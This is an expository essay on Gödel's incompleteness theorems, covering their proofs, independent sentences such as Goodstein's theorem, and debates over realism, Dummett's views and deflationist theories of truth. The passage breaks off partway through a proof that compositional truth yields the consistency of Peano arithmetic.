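# Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Tell Us About Reality or Only About Knowledge?

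## What the theorems prove, and four kinds of claim drawn from them

The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published his two incompleteness theorems in mathematical logic in 1931. They concern formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. The first theorem is that any formal system that is free of contradiction and can handle a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some statements of arithmetic open, meaning that it can prove neither the statement nor its negation. The second is that no such system can prove its own freedom from contradiction. Within a few years Alfred Tarski proved a related theorem about truth, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved others about computation. These are all limitative results, which are theorems that no system or method of a given kind can prove, decide or define everything of a given sort.

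The theorems are about proof, but many writers draw conclusions from them about the world. Some infer that mathematical objects exist independently of us, or that certain questions have no answer. Others infer that minds are not machines, or that no computer could simulate the universe. Whether any of this follows depends on details that short accounts often omit, especially the conditions under which the theorems hold and the exact sense in which the open statements are unprovable.

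### Formal systems, truth and the standard model

A formal system F has a precisely defined language, a set of axioms and rules of inference. A computer can check whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given list of sentences is a proof, so it can list F's theorems by generating every possible proof in turn. Two such systems come up constantly. Peano arithmetic (PA) has axioms for zero, the successor operation (which takes each number to the next), addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. ZFC, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, is strong enough to derive all ordinary mathematics.

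A formal system F is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. F is complete if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so it is trivially complete. The interesting question is whether a system can be both consistent and complete.

Soundness, unlike the two properties already defined, involves truth. F is sound if it proves only true sentences. In arithmetic, "true" means true in the standard model, the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A model of F is any structure in which F's axioms hold, and the axioms of arithmetic have unintended models besides the standard one. A sound system is always consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system need not be sound.

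### The first theorem and its proof

The first theorem, in the form it has had since 1936, is that if a consistent formal system F contains Robinson arithmetic, then F's language contains a sentence that F neither proves nor refutes. Such a sentence is independent of F. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, is a weak theory with seven axioms about successor, addition and multiplication. The theorem also applies to ZFC, whose language is about sets, because one can translate Q into it.

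Some theories that don't meet the theorems' conditions are complete. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is one, and Tarski showed that the elementary theory of the real numbers and elementary Euclidean geometry are also complete. When a system does meet the conditions, adding its independent sentence as a new axiom doesn't make it complete, because the enlarged system meets the same conditions and has an independent sentence of its own.

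In *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* (1931), Gödel began by turning sentences into numbers. He gave each basic sign a number (1 for "0", 3 for the successor sign "S", 5 for negation) and encoded a string of signs as a product of successive primes with those numbers as exponents. The string S0, which denotes the number one, becomes 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Since every number factors into primes in only one way, a computer can recover the string from its code.

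A proof is a finite list of sentences, so it also has a code. "x codes a proof of the sentence with code y" is therefore a relation between two numbers, and a computer can check whether any given pair stands in it. There is a formula Prf(x, y) that F proves for each pair that stands in the relation and refutes for each pair that does not. The provability formula Prov(y) is short for "there is a number x such that Prf(x, y)".

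The next step produces a sentence that concerns its own provability. List all the formulas that have one open place for a number, and consider the following property of a number n: F does not prove the sentence that results from putting n into the open place of the n-th formula. Thanks to the coding, some formula with one open place expresses this property, and that formula must stand somewhere in the list, say at place q. Now put q into its open place. The result is a sentence G, which holds exactly if F does not prove the sentence that results from putting q into the q-th formula. That sentence is G. Gödel remarked in a footnote that nothing here is circular, since G concerns a definite string of signs that merely turns out to be G. Logicians call G the Gödel sentence of F, and F itself proves the equivalence

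G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝),

where ⌜G⌝ is the code of G, ¬ means "not" and ↔ means "if and only if".

If F proved G, some number would code the proof. F could prove that it does, and so F would prove Prov(⌜G⌝). By the equivalence, F would also prove ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), a contradiction. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G.

Suppose instead that F proved ¬G. By the equivalence, F would then prove that some number codes a proof of G. But no number does, as the previous step established, and F can prove this for each number separately. This is not a contradiction, because no single proof in F covers all the infinitely many cases. Gödel therefore assumed a stronger condition than consistency, called ω-consistency (omega-consistency). It forbids F from proving that some number has a property while also proving, for each number, that it lacks the property. A weaker condition, 1-consistency, is enough. It requires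 that F prove no false sentence of the form "there is a number with such-and-such a mechanically checkable property".

In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption by using a different sentence, R, which is true exactly if, for every number that codes a proof of R, some smaller number codes a proof of ¬R. Suppose a consistent F proved ¬R, and let m code the proof. F can prove that no number up to m codes a proof of R, and that for every larger number, m is a smaller number that codes a proof of ¬R. So F would also prove R, contradicting its consistency. A similar argument shows that F does not prove R. Consistency alone is therefore enough for incompleteness, even in a system that proves falsehoods.

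### The second theorem

The coding also lets F's language express the claim that F is consistent. Let Cons(F) be the sentence ¬Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝), which holds exactly if no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in F. By the second theorem, a consistent F that contains enough arithmetic does not prove Cons(F). The standard proofs need somewhat more arithmetic than Q, something like primitive recursive arithmetic, which is between Q and PA in strength.

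The argument builds on half of the first proof, which established that if F is consistent, F does not prove G. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside F, so F proves that Cons(F) implies G. If F also proved Cons(F), it would prove G, which a consistent F does not do.

The second incompleteness theorem depends on how one writes the consistency sentence. F can prove a sentence that looks like a statement of its own consistency if that sentence uses Rosser's modified notion of proof instead of the ordinary one. The theorem therefore sets conditions on the provability formula, and the ordinary formula meets them.

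The theorem also gives a simple example of a system that is consistent but not sound. If F is consistent, it does not prove Cons(F), so adding ¬Cons(F) as an axiom produces no contradiction. Yet the new system proves that F is inconsistent, and hence that the new system is inconsistent too, and both statements are false.

### Truth, and the completeness theorem

Gödel first arrived at incompleteness in 1930 by noticing that arithmetical truth cannot be defined within arithmetic, a result now called Tarski's theorem. No formula True(x) in the language of arithmetic holds of exactly the codes of the true sentences. If there were one, the construction that produced G would produce a sentence L that holds exactly if True(⌜L⌝) fails, and L would be true exactly if it was not. Provability in F, however, is defined by the formula Prov(y), so the provable sentences and the true ones cannot be the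 same collection. If F is sound, some truths are therefore not provable in it. The limit is relative to a language, since set theory can define truth for the sentences of arithmetic but not for its own.

Gödel's completeness theorem, proved in 1929, is compatible with the incompleteness theorem because the two use "complete" in different senses. The completeness theorem applies to systems in first-order logic, the standard logic in which variables range over individual objects. PA and ZFC are both systems of this kind. The theorem states that F proves every sentence that holds in all models of F, so the rules of logic are complete in the sense that they can derive everything that follows from the axioms. In the incompleteness theorem, the word describes the axioms, which are incomplete because some sentences can be neither proved nor disproved from them.

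Since F does not prove G, G is false in some model of F. In that model, some object satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of G", although none of 0, 1, 2 and so on does. The model must therefore contain extra elements that come after all the ordinary numbers. Logicians call such a model non-standard, and no axioms that meet the theorem's conditions can exclude such models.

### Undecidable problems and independent sentences

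"Undecidable" has two meanings, which Bjorn Poonen distinguishes in *Undecidable problems* (2012). Gödel used the word for a single sentence that a given set of axioms neither proves nor refutes, and "independent" is the better term for this. The word was later also applied to problems, meaning families of yes-or-no questions. A problem is undecidable if no single algorithm answers every question in the family correctly.

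The basic undecidable problem is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program eventually stops on a given input or runs forever. Turing proved that no algorithm solves it in all cases. If one did, we could use it to write a program H that, on input x, halts exactly if program number x does not halt on input x. H is itself a program, so it has a number, and when run on that number it halts exactly if it does not halt, which is a contradiction.

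Undecidable problems give rise to independent sentences. Suppose that F can express each question in a family as a sentence, and that F is sound at least for those sentences, so that it never proves a wrong answer. If F settled every one of them, an algorithm could answer any question in the family by listing F's theorems until either the sentence or its negation turned up. So if the problem is undecidable, F must leave some instance open. Poonen points out that it must leave infinitely many open, because an algorithm could handle a finite number of exceptions as special cases. In the halting problem, every program that F leaves open runs forever, because F can prove that a halting program halts by going through its finite run step by step.

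Unprovability does not imply undecidability. A single yes-or-no question is never an undecidable problem, since one of two trivial algorithms, "print yes" and "print no", gives the correct answer, whether or not anyone knows which. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (Shiraishi 2026) gives a less trivial example from quantum physics. It concerns a square grid of particles, each with d basic states, in which neighbours interact according to one fixed rule. The system is frustration-free if a single state of the whole grid gives every interaction its lowest possible energy. For each d there is a cutoff size such that checking one grid of that size settles the question for grids of all sizes, so an algorithm exists. Yet for some d there is a frustration-free system that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove to be frustration-free. Shiraishi reconciles the two results by showing that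 no algorithm computes the cutoff from d. In the unprovable case, ZFC proves that a cutoff exists, but there is no particular number that it proves to be a cutoff.

### A program that searches for a contradiction

Shiraishi's unprovable example uses a program that lists the theorems of F one after another and halts if it reaches 0 = 1. The program runs forever exactly when F is consistent, and F proves this elementary equivalence. If F also proved that the program runs forever, it would prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out. So if F is consistent, the program runs forever, but F cannot prove that it does.

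If F is 1-consistent, it cannot prove that the program halts, because that sentence is false and of the kind that 1-consistency prevents F from proving. Consistency alone does not rule out such a proof. The system formed by adding ¬Cons(F) to F proves that its own search will find a contradiction, although the search never ends. So unprovability requires only consistency, but independence requires 1-consistency.

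Adam Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, wrote out such a program in full for ZFC. It is a Turing machine, the simplest standard model of a computer, with 7,910 internal states. To keep it small, they made it look for a counterexample to a statement about graphs, due to Harvey Friedman, instead of searching through ZFC's theorems directly. If Friedman's statement is true, ZFC is consistent. They thought the number of states could be much smaller.

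Let BB(k) be the largest number of steps that any k-state machine takes before halting, among those that halt when started on a blank tape. BB(7,910) is a well-defined whole number, but ZFC cannot prove its value if a somewhat stronger set theory is consistent. If ZFC proved the value, one could follow the 7,910-state machine for that many steps inside ZFC, observe that it had not halted, and conclude that it never will, which ZFC cannot prove under the same assumption.

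### Four kinds of claim

People who agree on all of this still disagree about what it means. For *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (2026), the journalist Natalie Wolchover asked several logicians and philosophers and one physicist. The philosopher Rebecca Goldstein answered that formal rules do not capture everything we know to be true about numbers. Claus Kiefer, the physicist, argued that space and time are discrete. The logician Rachael Alvir, asked whether some mathematical questions have no answer, said that "the mathematical results, on their own, cannot settle the question".

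These answers are not all about the same thing. Take the contradiction-searching program for ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is 1-consistent. At least four kinds of claim about the program are easy to run together:

- What a formal system proves: ZFC does not prove that the program runs forever.
- What anyone could know: no reasoning that people could ever come to accept would show that the program runs forever.
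- Whether there is a determinate fact: it is definitely true or definitely false that the program runs forever, whether or not anyone can find out.
- What exists: the numbers that count the program's steps exist independently of human thought.

Claims about proof and knowledge are epistemic. Claims about determinate facts and existence are ontological, because they concern how things are, regardless of what anyone knows. The four kinds of claim are largely independent. Someone can hold that the program definitely runs forever without believing in a realm of numbers, or believe in such a realm and still think that people will eventually learn everything about it.

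Only the claim about ZFC is a theorem. Each of the others follows from it only with an added premise. To infer that nobody could know that the program runs forever, one must assume that ZFC contains every method of proof that people could come to accept. To infer that there is no fact of the matter, one might assume that a mathematical sentence is true or false only if accepted axioms settle it. To infer that numbers exist independently, one must assume that facts we cannot prove require objects that make them hold.

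Such premises are sometimes doubtful but seldom silly, and the one about knowledge is an example. Panu Raatikainen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, calls it a common misunderstanding that the first theorem shows there to be truths that nobody can prove. The theorem concerns provability in a particular system, and a sentence that F leaves undecided can be proved in other systems, trivially in one that has it as an axiom. Gödel noted in 1931 that his independent sentences become provable once further levels of sets are added to the system. But Raatikainen grants that proving a truth beyond ZFC requires principles that mathematicians today would not regard as unproblematic and conclusive. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel took up the question of whether any sentence is absolutely undecidable, beyond every proof that human reason could come to accept.

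The arguments from incompleteness to platonism (the view that mathematical objects exist independently of human thought), to the nature of minds and to the structure of the physical world all have this form, and the way to test each one is to examine its added premise. Kiefer states his explicitly, that a final theory of physics should have no undecidable statements. Other writers leave theirs unstated, so the reader has to work out what premise would make the inference valid and ask whether there is any reason to believe it apart from the conclusion.

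David Hilbert, a leading mathematician of the time, had hoped to secure mathematics by proving its consistency with elementary, "finite" methods. Gödel wrote in 1931 that his second theorem did not refute this hope, because there might be finite proofs that cannot be expressed in the systems to which the theorem applies. The refutation needs the added premise that no such proofs exist. Most logicians have since accepted that premise, based on a separate analysis of what finite methods are.

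## The unprovable sentence of Peano arithmetic

The Gödel sentence G of Peano arithmetic (PA) is unprovable in PA, but other systems prove it. The usual argument that G is true assumes that PA is consistent. Short accounts of the first theorem often leave out both points and describe G simply as "true but unprovable".

### Where the truth of G comes from

PA proves that its own consistency implies G. It also proves the converse, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, so a system that fails to prove even one, such as G, must be consistent. PA therefore proves

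G ↔ Cons(PA),

although a consistent PA does not prove either side. Raatikainen, in *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, infers that our reasons for believing G are exactly as good as our reasons for believing that PA is consistent. Anyone who begins the proof with "suppose that the system is consistent" has already assumed G.

Some people feel they can see directly that a Gödel sentence is true, because it holds exactly if it is unprovable, but Raatikainen gives a counterexample. In 1940 the philosopher W. V. Quine published a system of logic, ML, in a book that ended with a proof of Gödel's theorem for it. Rosser later showed that ML was inconsistent, so it proved every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, which was therefore false.

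Hardly anyone expects PA to turn out inconsistent, and Raatikainen calls the evidence for its consistency overwhelming. For set theories that assume extremely large infinite sets, he thinks the only evidence of consistency is that they seem to describe a coherent notion and that nobody has yet derived a contradiction from them. We can therefore be less certain that the Gödel sentences of those theories are true.

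Some stronger systems prove G without assuming it or Cons(PA), from principles that people accept for independent reasons. In a 1931 footnote, Gödel traced the incompleteness of all formal systems to the fact that "the formulation of ever higher types can be continued into the transfinite". Types are levels, starting with numbers, then sets of numbers, then sets of those sets, and so on. In *The impact of the incompleteness theorems on mathematics*, the logician Solomon Feferman explains why adding a level helps. Once sets of numbers are available, one can define truth for the sentences of PA and prove that the axioms are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth. Every theorem of PA is then true, and since 0 = 1 is false, PA does not prove it. Adding the next level makes it possible to prove the enlarged system's own Gödel sentence in the same way. PA with suitable axioms about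 truth also proves G. G is therefore undecidable only relative to PA and similar systems.

These proofs will not persuade someone who doubts PA, because the stronger systems include PA and add to it.

### Gentzen's consistency proof

In 1936 the logician Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA without assuming all of PA. His proof uses ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2, and much later ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The first ordinal beyond all such towers of ωs is ε₀ (epsilon-zero). Every ordinal below ε₀ has a finite name, so a computer can compare any two of them.

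Every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends. A step down from ω, for instance, lands on a finite number, which leaves only finitely many further steps. Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every derivation in PA and gave a procedure that would turn any derivation of a contradiction into another such derivation with a smaller ordinal. A contradiction in PA would therefore start an endless decreasing sequence of ordinals, which is impossible.

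The proof needs only elementary operations on symbols, apart from the claim that no sequence of ordinals below ε₀ decreases forever. PA can prove the corresponding claim for each particular ordinal below ε₀, but not for all of them at once, because it would then prove its own consistency. Gentzen's assumptions are weaker than PA in allowing induction only for simple, mechanically checkable properties, rather than for every property PA's language can express, but stronger in applying it along a much longer ordering. Whether the proof should reassure a doubter depends on which kind of induction seems more evident. But it does give reasons to believe G that do not depend on trusting all of PA.

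### Models in which G is false

If PA is consistent, then Cons(PA), and with it G, is false in some non-standard model of PA. In that model, an element c that is not an ordinary number satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1". Every element except 0 has a predecessor, so we can keep subtracting 1 from c, but we never reach an ordinary number. Decoding c gives a sequence whose length is also not an ordinary number. A proof is a finite list of sentences, so c does not code a proof.

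Most logicians still call G true because "true", for a sentence of arithmetic, means true in the standard model. *Gödelian sentences and semantic arguments* (Sandu, 2020) quotes the British philosopher Michael Dummett's 1963 argument that G is true in that model. G is a statement about all numbers, and a calculation confirms it for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Any model in which G is false must therefore contain something besides the ordinary numbers. Dummett thought that the step from all the instances to the general statement rests on "our clear intuitive conception of the structure of the model". Sandu thinks that formal versions of the argument also rest on this conception.

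A sceptic can doubt that we have a clear conception of the ordinary numbers, since no axioms that a computer could list exclude the extra elements. But the same doubt applies to the notion of proof, because a proof in PA is a list whose length is an ordinary number. If it is unclear which elements of a model are ordinary, it is equally unclear which lists are proofs, and so what it means to say that PA does not prove G. Anyone who uses Gödel's theorem to cast doubt on the standard model therefore relies on the notion they are questioning. This is a good reason to think that G is determinately true or false, but not that numbers are objects.

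### Goodstein's theorem

G seems artificial, and for decades logicians looked for ordinary mathematical statements that PA can neither prove nor disprove. In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found one, a variant of a known theorem about colourings of finite sets. A theorem that Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 is an easier example to explain.

Take a whole number and write it as a sum of powers of 2. Write the exponents as sums of powers of 2 too, and so on until no number larger than 2 remains. For example, 266 becomes 2^(2^(2+1)) + 2^(2+1) + 2. Now replace every 2 by 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in the same way with powers of 3, replace every 3 by 4, subtract 1, and continue until you reach 0. If you start at 3, the sequence is short:

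| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 + 1 | ω + 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | ω |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From base 4 on, the number is smaller than the base, so changing the base has no effect and only the subtraction changes the number. If you start at 4, the sequence goes 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for an extremely long time. It first reaches 0 after about 10^121,210,700 steps, according to Kirby and Paris's *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic* (1982). Goodstein's theorem is that the sequence reaches 0 from any starting number.

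The last column of the table shows the idea of the proof. Changing the base does not change the ordinal, because ω stands in for both the old base and the new one, and subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. The ordinals therefore always decrease, even when the numbers in the sequence grow enormously. Since they cannot decrease forever, the sequence must end, which it can do only at 0. The ordinals are all below ε₀, so the proof relies on the same principle as Gentzen's.

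For any particular starting number, PA can prove, by computing each term, that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0. Kirby and Paris showed that PA cannot prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, and they attribute this to the immense length of the sequences. If PA proves that a computation ends for every input, the computation's running time must eventually stay below one of the functions g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, where gₙ measures how long a certain kind of countdown from a tower of n ωs lasts. The lengths of Goodstein sequences eventually outgrow all of these functions.

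Their proof uses an unintended model of PA with an extra element c for which, in the model, the countdown from a tower of c ωs never finishes. If PA proved Goodstein's theorem, the theorem would hold in this model too. The sequence starting from a tower of c twos would then reach 0, so the countdown would finish, which is a contradiction. Andrés Eduardo Caicedo later computed the lengths of Goodstein sequences on a standard scale of fast-growing functions, and the unprovability follows immediately from his result.

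### When independence implies truth

Many statements in mathematics have the form "no number has property P", where a computer can check whether a given number has P. Cons(PA) is one, with P(n) meaning that n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. Goldbach's conjecture is another, with P(n) meaning that n is an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes.

If a statement of this kind is false, then some number n has the property, and a finite calculation shows that it does. PA can carry out this calculation, so PA refutes the statement. Therefore, if PA does not refute the statement, the statement is true. Feferman notes the odd consequence that proving such a statement independent of PA also proves the statement. For example, a proof that PA leaves Goldbach's conjecture open would also prove the conjecture. As of 2006, he knew of no well-known problem of this form that anyone had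 shown to be independent of PA.

Using the rule to show that a statement is true requires assuming at least that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent system refutes every statement.

The rule also applies only to statements whose counterexamples could be confirmed by a finite calculation. According to Goodstein's theorem, every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. A counterexample would be a sequence that goes on forever, which no such calculation could confirm, so the theorem's independence from PA does not show that it is true. The reason to believe it is the argument from ordinals. The rule does not apply to the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, or to the continuum hypothesis in set theory, where a counterexample would be an infinite set.

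### Adding consistency statements

If PA cannot prove its own consistency, the obvious response is to add Cons(PA) as an axiom. Sandu quotes the logician John Myhill's 1960 argument for doing so. Myhill argued that anyone who uses certain methods of proof, and then states them explicitly, is committed to the claim that they never lead to a falsehood such as 0 = 1. Gödel's coding turns this claim into a sentence of arithmetic that the original methods cannot prove.

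The new system, PA(1), does not prove its own consistency either, so adding Cons(PA(1)) gives a stronger system PA(2), and so on. PA(ω) combines the axioms of all these systems. The second theorem applies to it as well, so the process continues with PA(ω + 1) and on through the ordinals.

Turing studied such sequences in 1939. As Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) point out in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, stating the consistency of PA(ω) in arithmetic requires a specific description of its axioms, which depends on a program that represents the ordinal ω. Different programs can represent the same ordinal and still lead to systems with different theorems. Turing proved that for every true sentence of the form "no number has property P", where P is mechanically checkable, some program for ω + 1 leads to a system that proves the sentence.

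This sounds like a way around incompleteness, but it relies on a trick. Michael Rathjen and Wilfried Sieg, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory*, show that the trick works even without any infinite ordinals. Applied to Goldbach's conjecture, it runs as follows:

1. Describe a system whose axioms are those of PA, together with 0 = 1 if some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes.
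2. If the conjecture is true, the extra clause never applies, and the description picks out exactly the axioms of PA.
3. If the conjecture is false, the system has 0 = 1 as an axiom and is inconsistent.
4. So the consistency of the system, under this description, implies the conjecture, and PA can prove this implication.

Adding the consistency statement to PA therefore gives a system that proves Goldbach's conjecture. But only someone who knows that the conjecture is true can know that the description fits PA, and hence that the new axiom expresses only PA's consistency. Turing's own construction puts the trick into the program for ω, which searches for a counterexample while it lists the systems. If it finds one, it adds a system that makes PA(ω) inconsistent.

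Turing had also conjectured that a stronger kind of axiom would eventually yield every truth of arithmetic. These axioms, called local reflection principles, have the form "if the system proves A, then A", for each sentence A. Feferman refuted the conjecture in 1962 but proved that a slightly stronger version, uniform reflection, is enough. Its axioms have the form "for every number x, if the system proves A(x), then A(x)". For every true sentence of arithmetic, some program for an ordinal of at most ω^(ω^(ω+1)) leads to a system of this kind that proves it.

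Pakhomov and colleagues found the exact length of the process, which depends on how often a sentence alternates between "for every" and "there is". For true sentences that begin with "for every" and have 2n + 1 alternating blocks, a length of ω^n + 1 is always enough, but ω^n is not.

As with Turing's theorem, the difficulty is choosing the program. Rathjen and Sieg write that recognising the right one is at least as hard as recognising that the sentence is true. Making all the choices in advance does not help either. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that some path through the ordinals yields every arithmetical truth, but that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths themselves. The first theorem already implies that no computer could make the choices, because a computer that could would list all the truths of arithmetic, giving a complete formal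 system.

### Does truth go beyond proof altogether?

In any sound formal system that contains enough arithmetic, some truths are unprovable in that system. The claim that some truths have no acceptable proof at all is stronger. Vidal-Rosset surveys the debate over it in *Does Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem Prove That Truth Transcends Proof?* Realists hold that a sentence of arithmetic is true or false even if no one could ever find out which. Anti-realists, such as Neil Tennant, hold that every truth is provable in principle. Quine, a realist, thought that Gödel had settled the matter: "We used to think that mathematical truth consisted in provability." Anti-realists answer that Gödel's sentence G has a proof in a stronger system, so it is not an example of a truth without any proof.

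Raatikainen has a better argument against the anti-realist. If proofs must begin from self-evident truths, and every arithmetical truth has a proof, then there must be infinitely many self-evident principles that do not reduce to one another. The philosopher Hilary Putnam found this "quite incredible". Repeated reflection does not supply these principles, because it reaches every truth only if someone picks the right programs, and nothing makes the right ones self-evident. However, the argument assumes that every sentence of arithmetic is either true or false, an assumption Tennant rejects. He can say that a sentence with no possible proof or refutation is neither true nor false, and the theorem does not show otherwise.

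Dummett's 1963 paper concerned a related problem. He was sympathetic to the idea that a word's meaning consists in how people use it. But if we describe the use of "natural number" by a formal system, the system neither proves nor refutes G, while we seem to recognise that G is true. Wright (1994) explains that any systematic description will leave open some cases that our understanding settles. It can then look as if we understand numbers through a mental picture of the standard model that goes beyond our use of the word.

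Dummett replied that the concept of a ground for asserting something about all natural numbers is *indefinitely extensible*. From any precise description of such grounds, we can specify another ground that it leaves out. No single formal system therefore captures our use of "natural number", but the term's meaning can still be explained by that use. Dummett concluded that the concept of natural number is inherently vague.

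Gheorghiu (2026), in *On the Concept of Arithmetic Consequence*, recounts Crispin Wright's objection to Dummett. Gödel's construction shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, so Dummett also needs a proof of consistency. In general, no available proof would give a doubter real grounds for confidence, and a proof that merely spells out what we accept in accepting the axioms does not show that truth goes beyond every systematic description. Dummett conceded the main point and clarified that the rule for extending a system can be perfectly precise, and that only the collection it generates resists description. Moore (1998), in *More on "the philosophical significance of Gödel's theorem"*, thinks there was little to worry about, because someone can equate meaning with use without supposing that we could ever capture every arithmetical truth. Wrigley, in *Is the concept natural number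 vague?*, uses Feferman's completeness theorem to argue that the concept of a ground is not indefinitely extensible after all. Dummett could answer that the theorem guarantees a suitable program for each truth but gives us no way to recognise it, so it hardly describes the grounds people actually have.

Gheorghiu offers a mathematical version of Dummett's position. He starts from rules of inference for simple sentences and defines when a set of such rules *supports* a more complex sentence. A general statement is supported if its instance for each name in the language is supported. On this definition, PA supports Cons(PA) but does not prove it. Gheorghiu concludes that incompleteness can be a gap between two kinds of consequence that both come from PA's own rules, without any appeal to an independent realm of numbers. The result depends on which names the language contains. If there is a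 reserve of unused names, support and provability coincide. In the ordinary language of arithmetic, the only names are expressions such as 0, S0 and S0 + S0, which stand for ordinary numbers. A realist can therefore object that the choice of names plays the role that the standard model usually plays.

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a different doubt in remarks from 1937 and 1938, published after his death. He imagines someone who has a sentence meaning that it is itself unprovable in Bertrand Russell's system of logic, and who concludes that the sentence must be true but unprovable. Wittgenstein replies that we must ask "true in what system?" just as we ask "provable in what system?". If "true in Russell's system" means "proved in Russell's system", no sentence can be both true and unprovable there.

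Early commentators thought that Wittgenstein had misunderstood the proof, which concerns the manipulation of symbols and does not need the notion of truth. His remark therefore fails as an objection to the theorem. Azerki (2026), in *Wittgenstein's Reception of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, argues that he was instead describing how words such as "truth" and "proof", in the prose around the mathematics, tempt people into metaphysical theories. On this reading, he was asking a fair question about the phrase "true but unprovable". The usual answer, "true in the standard model", will satisfy only people who already think that the standard model makes sentences true independently of proof.

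Vidal-Rosset thinks that no theorem can settle the dispute between realists and anti-realists, and that only two positions are stable, meaning free of serious internal tension. Full platonism is stable if its defenders accept that our knowledge of mathematical objects is a mystery. Tennant's anti-realism is stable if its defenders give up the principle that every sentence is true or false. Vidal-Rosset considers Quine's view unstable because it combines realism about mathematics with the view that all knowledge comes from experience. He prefers anti-realism.

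At least one more position seems possible. Someone can hold, without believing in a realm of numbers, that PA is definitely either consistent or inconsistent, because a finite derivation of 0 = 1 either exists or does not. That is enough to give G a definite truth value, and this person can remain undecided about whether more complicated sentences, such as the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, always have one.

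## Whether incompleteness shows truth to be a substantial property

If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, its Gödel sentence G is true although PA does not prove it. Many people conclude that truth must be a real property of sentences, with a nature that goes beyond our methods of proof. Deflationists disagree because they hold that calling a sentence true adds nothing to asserting it, so truth has no such nature to discover. Stewart Shapiro, in 1998, and Jeffrey Ketland, in 1999, independently used Gödel's second theorem to argue against deflationism. Their argument relies on the fact that PA together with some obvious-looking principles about truth proves that PA is consistent, which PA alone does not.

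### Deflationism

Most deflationist theories start from sentences such as

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

Logicians call these T-sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth*, Tarski treated them as a test that any theory of truth must pass, and allowed that there could be more to say about truth. Deflationists think there is nothing more of substance to say. Vidal-Rosset quotes Tennant's description of the view: "Truth is not a substantial property whose metaphysical essence could be laid bare."

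Deflationists still think the word "true" is useful, because it lets us generalise. Someone who accepts every theorem of PA cannot assert them one by one, since there are infinitely many, but can say "all theorems of PA are true". Cieśliński points out in *Truth, Conservativeness, and Provability* that the deflationist Paul Horwich could see no other plausible function for the word.

Incompleteness alone does not undermine this view. To a deflationist, "G is true but PA does not prove it" means "G, and PA does not prove G", which is a claim about numbers and proofs. Deflationists need not equate truth with provability in PA or in any other system. Tennant holds that every truth is provable in principle, but this comes from his anti-realism, which other deflationists can reject.

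### Conservative theories of truth

Shapiro and Ketland wanted a way to test the slogan that truth is insubstantial. Suppose we extend a theory S with new vocabulary and axioms. The extended theory is *conservative* over S if it proves no sentence in the language of S that S does not already prove. It can still prove new sentences that contain the new vocabulary.

If "true" is only a device for generalising, then adding a theory of truth to PA should be conservative, meaning that it should not let us prove anything about numbers that we could not prove without it. Shapiro asked how "thin" the notion of truth could be if it did. Ketland argued that conservativeness makes truth dispensable, because any fact about numbers that we explain using truth can also be explained without it.

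The T-sentences pass this test, and a proof in Heck, in *The Logical Strength of Compositional Principles*, shows why. A derivation is finite, so it uses the T-sentences of only finitely many sentences, say A and B. Throughout the derivation, replace "x is true" with

(x = ⌜A⌝ and A) or (x = ⌜B⌝ and B).

This formula is in the language of PA, and PA proves the T-sentences for A and B when we read "true" in this way. The result is a derivation in PA, and any conclusion that did not contain "true" is unchanged.

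But the T-sentences are too weak to support general claims. They imply, for any particular A and B, that the sentence "A and B" is true exactly if A and B are both true, but they do not imply that this holds for all sentences. A better theory uses the clauses from Tarski's definition of truth, which explain the truth of complex sentences in terms of simpler ones:

- An equation is true if and only if both sides denote the same number.
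- A negation is true if and only if the sentence it negates is not true.
- A conjunction is true if and only if both parts are true.
- "For every x, A(x)" is true if and only if A(n) is true for every number n.

Similar clauses cover "or", "if" and "there is". They look as harmless as the T-sentences, all of which they imply.

### From truth to consistency

PA's induction axioms state that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There is one axiom for each property that PA's language can express. When we add the word "true", we can also allow induction for properties that we express with it. Call PA with Tarski's clauses and this extended induction CT, for "compositional truth". CT proves that PA is consistent in four steps:

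1. All axioms of PA are true. Apart from induction, there are only finitely many, and their T-sentences are enough to show this. For the induction axiom for A(x), suppose that A(0) is true and that A(n + 1) is true whenever A(n) is. By induction on the property "A(n) is true", A(n) is true for every n, so "for every x, A(x)" is true. The axiom is therefore true, and the same reasoning covers every formula A(x).
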